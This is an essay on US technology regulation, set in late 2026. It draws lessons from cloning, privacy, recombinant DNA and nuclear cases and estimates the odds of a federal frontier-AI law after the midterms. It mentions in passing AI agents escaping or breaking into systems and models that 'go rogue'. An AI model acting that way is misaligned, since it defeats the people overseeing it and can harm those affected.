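The bills to ban human cloning failed because their supporters disagreed about whether to allow it for research. Some wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, which would produce a child. Others also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create embryos for medical research. In 2001 the House rejected an exception for research by 178 to 249 and then passed a ban on both kinds by 265 to 162, as *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don’t lock it just yet* reported. It passed another ban in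 2003. Both bans died in the Senate. The Center for Public Integrity counted some 44 cloning bills in all. According to the Congressional Research Service, sponsors reintroduced the broad ban in the next Congress, but it failed again.

A ban can fail even when most legislators want one, if they disagree about what it should cover. Suppose 45 senators want to ban all human cloning, 45 want to ban only reproductive cloning, and 10 want no ban. If each group of 45 votes against the other's bill, both bills lose by 45 to 55, although 90 senators want to make it illegal to clone a baby. Opponents of embryo research had a reason to vote against the narrower ban, because they thought it would approve the creation of embryos that scientists would then destroy.

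With no federal law against cloning, California imposed a five-year ban on reproductive cloning in 1997, and about 15 states eventually passed laws on cloning. The FDA claimed in 1998 that nobody could try to clone a person without its permission. *Federal Policies on Cloning*, an account from around 2002 by the advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society, reported that there was still no federal statute against cloning.

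Legislators who agree that frontier models should be tested could deadlock in the same way over whether a testing law should override state laws. But much of the dispute over embryos came from abortion, which divides the parties more than AI does so far. Delay also matters more with AI. No company was selling human clones, so little happened while the Senate argued, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

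Social media privacy is a similar failure, but with a large industry involved. In March 2018, news organizations revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. A year later, in a poll for Verizon, 83% of registered voters supported a new national privacy law, and 73% strongly believed protections should be the same everywhere. Verizon had an interest in these results, since one federal law would be simpler for it than 50 state laws.

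In May 2019, Digiday's *'Privacy horse is sort of out of the barn'* described a federal privacy law as "all but inevitable." Technology companies had stopped resisting the idea, but according to a critical opinion article in The Hill, they wanted voluntary standards that would override stronger state laws.

California was the first state to act. Governor Jerry Brown signed its privacy act on June 28, 2018, about three months after the scandal, according to *The California Consumer Privacy Act*. The act lets people find out what data companies hold about them, ask for its deletion and refuse its sale. The legislature moved quickly because the real estate developer Alastair Mactaggart had written a privacy measure for the November ballot before the scandal, and he agreed to withdraw it if legislators passed a law in time. Companies preferred a statute because the legislature could amend it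 more easily than a ballot measure.

Other states were slower. Twenty-four considered data privacy bills in 2019, but only Illinois, Maine and Nevada enacted them, according to Route Fifty's *States Back Off on New Data Privacy Laws* (2019). Many bills stalled over technical details and industry complaints. About 20 states now have broad privacy laws.

In Congress, Republicans generally wanted a federal privacy law to override state ones, and Democrats generally wanted people to be able to sue companies. *A New Digital Age* (2022) blames partisan disagreements for the failure to pass a law. Those disagreements explain the early years better than 2022, when a compromise bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2. According to Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, California officials then lobbied against the bill because it would override parts of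 their state's law, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, sided with them. Another attempt failed in 2024.

The privacy case is a worrying precedent for supporters of a federal AI law because the same conditions hold for AI. Most people want a law, companies say they want one, and California already has its own. The main difference is that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, while a data leak is annoying or embarrassing for most people. Many of the people whose data Cambridge Analytica obtained never learned how it was used.

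### Scientists who regulated themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that their experiments could create new diseases, partly because the experiments used bacteria that live in humans. In 1973 and 1974, leading researchers called for a halt to the riskiest experiments. More than 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into detailed guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

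The warnings about recombinant DNA research came from insiders, as many of the AI warnings of 2026 did, and local politicians took them further. Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, told reporters that "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein" (Time, *Doomsday*). In the summer of 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research and later extended it by four months (The Harvard Crimson, *Red Tape and DNA*).

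A board of Cambridge residents studied the question during the pause. After hearing 75 hours of testimony, it unanimously decided that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council agreed unanimously in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted yes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Berkeley and San Diego also sought to regulate the research, according to a note to the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology in the City*.

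Evidence of what the wider public thought is poor. A decade later, in a survey from the Office of Technology Assessment (1987), about a quarter of Americans objected to any interference with nature and wished scientists had never learned to alter cells. Opinion may have been more hostile during the dispute, or most people may never have heard of it.

Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Harvard wanted federal standards, largely because of its friction with the city of Cambridge, and in 1977 Time described federal legislation as "impending." None of the bills passed. Senator Edward Kennedy's plan for a national commission died in a House committee, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh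 Carey vetoed it in 1977 after biologists lobbied hard against it.

Self-regulation reduced the pressure to legislate, for two reasons that may not apply to AI. First, the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw money from any laboratory that broke its guidelines, so scientists could not treat the guidelines as optional. Second, no experiment with the most commonly used bacterium produced harmful effects, and the NIH relaxed its rules for that work in 1979.

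The White House Accord of September 2026 sets out similar promises for AI companies, but no government agency pays for most of their research, and the accord has no penalties. AI systems were also causing more incidents as they improved. AI might follow the path of recombinant DNA if auditors found nothing alarming for several years, but each new escape or break-in by an AI agent makes that less likely.

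### A nuclear accident that changed few minds

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but residents evacuated and people across the country followed the story. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, published in the journal Resources, reviewed more than 40 polls and found that support for nuclear power did not erode. In October 1978, Americans already opposed a plant in their own community by 56% to 35%. When pollsters repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers were almost the same.

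Other questions showed more change. In a poll described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power. But an equal share said it had no effect on their opinion, and only 23% wanted to close every plant. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa analyzed 26 years of polls and found strong support for new plants in the late 1970s, an even split after the accident, and growing opposition in the early 1980s. Rosa linked much of the later change to the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, so the accident may explain only part of the shift.

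Cohen and Lichter observed in their 1983 article *Nuclear Power* that utilities had ordered no new reactors since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and had cancelled many orders. They thought activists, worried citizens and the media had taken decisions away from experts. But the industry was in serious trouble before the accident. Utilities had ordered dozens of reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs were rising.

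New rules made the nuclear industry's problems worse without banning reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission temporarily stopped issuing operating licenses, and in 1980 it began requiring workable evacuation plans for the area around each plant. Suffolk County, on Long Island, had no authority over reactor safety, but in 1983 it concluded that no plan could evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in one. Its refusal in effect closed the finished Shoreham plant, which had cost about $6 billion. The owner agreed in 1989 to close the plant before it had ever operated commercially.

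States also found a way around federal control of nuclear safety. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because the state had an economic reason for it, namely that plants with nowhere to send their waste might become too expensive to run. If Congress overrides state AI safety rules, states could similarly use their control over land and electricity prices to slow data center construction.

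The comparison with data centers has limits, though. Nuclear plants took many years to build, so a delay of a year or two during construction added large interest costs. Data centers go up much faster, and a developer who loses one site can often use another. Blocking a reactor also removes the risk that it will melt down, while blocking a data center may not reduce the risk from AI, because the company can train the same model elsewhere.

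### Patterns and their exceptions

| Case | Polls | Trigger | Organized interests | Federal result | State and local result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Gallup asked about abortion, not drug rules | Newspaper story, July 1962 | Drug companies and doctors' groups against Kefauver's bill | Law requiring proof that drugs work | Little role | Under 3 months from the story, about 3 years from the first hearings |
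| Recombinant DNA | Little evidence from the time | Scientists' warnings, 1973–75 | Biologists and universities; environmental groups | NIH guidelines, no statute | Cambridge ordinance; veto in New York | 16 months from Asilomar to the guidelines |
| Nuclear power | 56% against a local plant before the accident, almost the same after | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Utilities; antinuclear groups | Licensing pause and evacuation rules | Limits on new plants in California and other states | About 1½ years to the evacuation rules |
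| Human cloning | About 90% called it wrong | Dolly, February 1997 | Religious and anti-abortion groups; medical researchers | Ban on federal funding, no statute | Laws in about 15 states | Under a year in California |
| GM food labels | 93% wanted labels | Vermont's law, July 2016 | Food companies; consumer groups | Disclosure law that overrides state labels | Vermont's law, in force for four weeks | About 2 years from Vermont's vote; labels mandatory after 7½ |
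| Social media privacy | 83% wanted a national law | Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | Technology companies; privacy groups; California officials | $5 billion fine for Facebook, no general law | California's law, then about 20 states | 3 months in California; no general federal law after more than 8 years |

In these cases, the size of the public majority was a very poor predictor of regulation. More than 80% of the public took the same side on each of cloning, GM food labels and privacy, but Congress passed only one, weakened law across the three issues. After the Three Mile Island accident, public opinion barely moved at first, yet nuclear rules changed a great deal.

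Having a draft ready helped in the fastest cases. Kefauver already had a bill when the thalidomide story broke, and Mactaggart had a ballot measure when the Cambridge Analytica story did. The 1938 law that first required safety tests for drugs had a similar history. Bills had been making little progress in Congress when a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. But the twelve recombinant DNA bills and 44 cloning bills show that drafting a bill is easier than passing one. A ready draft lets legislators act before attention fades if enough of them already agree on what it should contain.

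Visible victims also seem to help a law pass. Only the thalidomide scare had injured babies whose photographs newspapers could print, and only the law that followed it passed unanimously. Fears about cloning and recombinant DNA concerned harm that had not happened, and Congress passed no law on either. GM labeling is an exception because it became law without any proven victims. Public fear of the food mattered less there, since companies wanted Congress to act in response to Vermont's labeling law. On this evidence, rules to protect teenagers from chatbots have a better precedent than rules against loss of control over AI.

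State laws led companies to seek a federal standard for both food labeling and privacy. Congress overrode Vermont's food labeling law but did not pass the privacy bill. Vermont has one member of the House, while California had 53 in 2022, including the speaker, and its officials preferred no federal privacy law to one weaker than the state's own. The leading state laws on frontier AI come from California, New York and Illinois, so a bill that overrides them would face opposition more like that to the privacy bill. Those states might still accept a federal law at least as strict as their own.

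Promises of self-restraint helped biologists avoid legislation on recombinant DNA. They had asked for limits before anyone accused them of harm. When Facebook came under suspicion in 2018, it restricted outside access to its data, but California still passed a new law within months. AI company employees made a request similar to the biologists' in July 2026, but their employers kept competing to build stronger models, which makes promises of restraint harder to believe.

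### Why the six cases can't supply odds

The six cases were chosen to include both scares that led to a federal law and scares that didn't, so the two laws among them don't mean that AI has a one-in-three chance of a federal law. Replacing human cloning with the poisonous medicine of 1937 would raise the share to one in two without changing anything about AI.

A longer list of famous scares would have a similar problem, because people remember scares partly for what followed. Suppose the country has had 100 technology scares and ten led to a federal law. If historians still write about eight of those ten but only 16 of the other 90, a third of the 24 scares in their books would have led to a law, even though the true share is one in ten. The bias could run the other way for some kinds of scare, since Congress sometimes fixes a problem so quickly that few people remember the controversy.

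The patterns are no more reliable than the odds. With six cases and at least as many possible explanations, some explanation will seem to fit almost any outcome. Anyone who already knows the outcomes will also notice the features that fit them. Researchers could guard against this by listing every technology that dominated the news for at least a week in, say, the 1970s and 1990s, recording whether a bill was ready and whether there were victims, and only then looking up what Congress did over the next ten years.

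Congress has also changed since 1962, when Democrats held nearly two-thirds of the Senate and senators rarely filibustered ordinary bills. Today, a bill responding to a scandal as shocking as thalidomide might pass unanimously, but a bill responding to a less shocking one would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, which the 2013 bill on background checks for gun buyers failed to get.

Most of these scares were also about technologies that changed slowly. Thalidomide stayed the same drug, and a reactor built in 1979 had much the same dangers ten years later. AI models improve within months, so the public may face a series of different scares instead of one that fades. That would give legislators more chances to pass a law, though a bill written after one scare might not cover the next.

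## How the new Congress changes the odds of a federal law

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 3, 2027, and many of them campaigned against AI companies. They can pass an AI bill in the House without Republican votes, but they need a few in the Senate. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need many more in both houses.

### The votes a bill needs

The Senate count became final when Mary Peltola won Alaska (The National, *US midterms 2026*, November 18, 2026). Two House seats, Louisiana's 5th and 6th districts, still await runoffs because no candidate in either district won a majority in November (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

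| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 173 (17%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |

These figures hold if everyone votes and every Democrat supports the bill. If Democrats win both runoffs, a House override will take 28 Republicans instead of 30. Overriding a veto is harder in the Senate because a quarter of the Republicans there would have to vote against a president of their own party.

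The Democrats' large House majority makes small factions less powerful. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) quotes Michele Swers, a professor of government at Georgetown University, as saying that small groups can "wield a lot of influence" when a majority is narrow. In the new House, 42 Democrats could vote against an AI bill and it would still pass. Defections matter more in the Senate, where a bill opposed by five Democrats would need nine Republican votes instead of four.

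Democrats could end the 60-vote threshold, since a simple majority of senators can change how the chamber applies its rules, as it did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. Then 56 votes would be more than enough to pass an AI bill, but Trump could still veto it.

### How strict the competing proposals are

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require independent audits, risk-management plans and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

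According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026), the act would also give a cabinet secretary an emergency power to restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The fine for each violation would be up to $10 million per day, so a company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $300 million. The largest fine under New York's amended RAISE Act is $3 million. The act would also limit the government, because no federal official could use any other power to restrict a model on these grounds.

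The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, has similar aims. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check developers' work, and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. Jacobs's office announced the bill on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the sponsors had published only an outline and were still asking experts for advice on the text. Details such as who picks the auditors could make it much stricter or weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

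Emergency shutdown powers have support in both parties. A bill from Democrat Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

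Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has a framework that calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The article also mentions a Senate bill that Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating. In October the two sides seemed far from a deal, so it was too early to say how strict the bill would be.

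In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan goes further than an emergency shutdown power because the government could act before a dangerous model existed. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan is an outline for legislators to adopt, not a bill.

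Other Democratic proposals go beyond testing. In October, Trahan published a bill on developers' liability, which would matter most after someone had been harmed. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a public jobs program for people who lose work to AI. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, and Sanders had already proposed halting construction of large data centers.

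### What each proposal does to state laws

The federal bills differ most over state laws. The first draft from Obernolte and Trahan, known as GAAIA, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive duties on developers to prevent catastrophes from frontier AI, which would presumably keep a fourth state from passing a law like New York's.

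That change won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of AI companies, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group Brad Carson leads, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

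Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling," meaning states could add stronger protections. A developer would then have to follow the federal law, the audit rules in Illinois and any new state requirements. Cantwell's framework doesn't discuss preemption. The policy analyst Adam Thierer responded that there would be no effective national framework unless Cantwell made a serious effort to override state laws on frontier models.

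This dispute could defeat a bill even if more than 60 senators want some federal AI law. The following vote counts are hypothetical:

| What the bill does to state laws | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides most state AI laws | 44 | 14 | 58 |
| Overrides only new state rules on catastrophic risk | 52 | 9 | 61 |
| Leaves state laws alone | 56 | 3 | 59 |

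Only the middle version passes, and it would fail if two more Democrats opposed it. The human cloning bans failed amid a similar disagreement. Compromise on AI is easier in one respect, because legislators can adjust the extent of preemption. For example, they could protect existing state laws or let preemption expire after a few years.

### What could stop a law

**Divisions among Democrats.** Democrats won in very different places with very different candidates. A party insider told Irwin that there is no plan, "just various tribes warring in the dark." Irwin and colleagues describe several camps: progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions of the same ideas, incrementalists who would start with disclosure rules that states already have, and members who have adopted the AI safety groups' demands for audits and limits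 on chip exports. Many other members are new to the subject.

The contest to lead Senate Democrats could help the party settle on an AI plan. On November 19, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter asking the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" on AI. Hickenlooper wanted independent evaluation of AI systems, a select committee on AI, and consideration of a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human help. Van Hollen replied within days, promising mandatory evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, action on the cost of data centers, and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026).

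A new committee would draw attention to AI, but it could also delay a bill while senators argued about which committee should write it. In 2023 Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in closed meetings, which *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls a "consequential mistake." Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the meetings at the time, so they are not neutral judges, and open hearings might not have produced a law either. But closed meetings leave voters with little idea of who is blocking which proposals.

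The outgoing Congress can still pass laws until January 3, and some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would use this lame-duck session to pass a bill overriding state laws. Republicans have 53 senators until then, so they would need seven Democrats to end debate. Hashim and Irwin expected none of the major bills to pass in 2026. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House run by Democratic leaders who were annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them.

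Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition because they don't want to offend the new Congress and are preparing for a possible Democratic president after 2028. Amodei's plan fits that expectation. But companies can support testing in general and still lobby against requiring approval before release, or ask for preemption in return for their support. They can also argue that Congress should wait to see how the voluntary White House Accord works. Their support may not persuade Republicans. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios.

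**Competing business.** Democrats also plan to investigate Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and the Commerce Department. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Democrats can start an investigation without Republican votes or the president's signature, so doing so is much easier than passing a law. An investigation may uncover evidence that helps a bill, but one that accuses Trump's commerce secretary of corruption could also make the president less willing to sign the bill.

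### What Trump has said

In September 2026, Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax" and promised not to support guardrails. His tone shifted over the next two months:

- In early October, the White House unveiled a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.
- In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.
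- On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

Trump's view of whether AI is dangerous has changed more than his view of whether companies should face binding rules. The last statement came two weeks after his party's defeat, so the election had not yet led him to publicly favor a strong law. But because he doesn't mind guardrails and opposes only robust regulation, he could still sign a bill and describe it as guardrails. He could also let a bill become law without his signature by doing nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

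Trump has tried to limit state AI laws since 2025, so he may not sign a federal AI law unless it preempts them. Preemption is the provision most likely to win his support, but many Democrats refuse to accept it. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill he badly wants, such as the annual defense bill, so that he could block the rules only by vetoing the whole bill. That bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate.

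### Hashim's prediction and the case against it

In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that neither Congress nor Trump seemed likely to act on the dangers of AI. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

On November 4, Hashim wrote that strong legislation now looked much more likely. He expected Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that would set tougher safety standards than the FRONTIER Act, require testing and approval of the most powerful models, and preempt state law more narrowly. He argued that Democrats had less need to compromise, Republicans would be more willing to defy a weakened president, and legislators were less afraid of the industry's super PACs. He also thought Trump might sign the bill, because Trump hates losing and could turn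 on the advisers whose advice had led to defeat.

Hashim's prediction is specific enough to turn out wrong. It would be wrong if Congress passed a law that required audits but let companies release models without approval, even though that would be the strongest AI law in US history. He gave no probability, so "much more likely" could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 30% to 70%.

His argument is weakest on the Republicans who remain. Many of those with the most reason to defy Trump represented competitive seats that Democrats now hold. The remaining Republicans tend to come from safer seats, where they may worry more about a primary challenger backed by Trump than about a Democrat. Democrats need only four of the 44 Republican senators to reach 60 votes, which is quite achievable, but finding the eleven needed to override a veto would be much harder.

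Other observers are more cautious. In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said there was an opening for regulation but its direction was "very much up for grabs." He recalled that the opening after ChatGPT appeared had lasted about six months. In the same discussion, Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society said that politicians of every kind now say they are against AI and will present very different policies as standing up to the industry. Voters who can't tell these policies apart may reward politicians for a weak one.

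Juan Londono of the Cato Institute reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Hashim. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that a bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, so Congress has reason to write modest rules. Cato generally opposes regulation and would welcome that result. But the argument doesn't depend on Cato's preferences, because veto threats often change what legislators put in a bill.

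*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, also predicts that the midterms will settle only part of the dispute, and that they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. It notes that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. If investors expected a strict AI bill to push shares down further, the bill's opponents would have another argument to take to Trump.

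### An illustrative estimate

None of these predictions comes with a number, but an example can show which obstacle matters most. Suppose a strong bill, with mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models, has an 80% chance of reaching the Senate floor by the end of 2028. If it gets there, it has a 50% chance of winning 60 votes, and if it wins them, a 40% chance of surviving the president. The example leaves out the House, where Democrats can pass the bill alone. The chance of a law is then:

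0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%

The 40% assumes that Trump has a 35% chance of signing and that Congress has an 8% chance of overriding him if he doesn't. The total is 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.08), or about 40%, nearly all of it from the chance that he signs.

Higher salience could improve every step. Democratic leaders would have more reason to schedule a vote, Republican senators in competitive states would have more to fear from voting no, and Trump might want credit for acting. All the percentages here are made up for illustration:

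| Step | Chance now | Chance with higher salience | Chance of a law if only this step improves | Chance of a law if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill reaches the Senate floor | 80% | 90% | 18% | 20% |
| Bill gets 60 votes | 50% | 65% | 21% | 32% |
| Trump signs, or Congress overrides | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| **All three** | **16%** | **29%** | | |

Higher salience nearly doubles the chance of a law, because small gains at each step multiply. The last column shows which steps have the most room for improvement. A president certain to sign would add 24 percentage points, while a guaranteed floor vote would add only four.

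The example probably still understates Trump's importance, because it treats the Senate vote and his decision as separate. Many Republican senators will wait to see what he wants. Suppose he has a 35% chance of supporting the bill, and that the bill then has a 90% chance of getting 60 votes. If he opposes it, the chance of 60 votes falls to 30%, and the chance of an override after that is 10%. With the same 80% chance of a floor vote, the result is:

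0.8 × [(0.35 × 0.9) + (0.65 × 0.3 × 0.1)] = 0.27, or 27%

A federal law is now more likely than before, at about 27%, because the bills that pass the Senate are mostly ones Trump supports. The overall chance of getting 60 votes is still about 50%. About 25 of those 27 percentage points come from cases in which he backs the bill. If the chance of his support rises by ten points, the chance of a law rises to 34%. A ten-point rise in the chance of getting 60 votes against his wishes leaves it at about 27%, because he can still veto the bill.

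Voters have less direct influence over this step than over the others. Trump can't run for president again, so public concern has to reach him through Republicans who fear the 2028 election, his advisers, or his wish to be popular. An incident involving a dangerous AI system might prompt him to act faster than a gradual rise in public concern would. The companies' safety failures seem to have had that effect before the accord.

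A weaker bill would have much better odds. Congress could require the disclosures that California and New York already demand, or protect children from chatbots, a subject that Trump's order against state laws exempted. If such a bill had a 90% chance of reaching the floor, an 80% chance of then getting 60 votes and a 70% chance of then avoiding or surviving a veto, it would have about a 50% chance of becoming law. A Congress that wanted to show voters a result before 2028 might well choose that bill over the one Hashim predicted.
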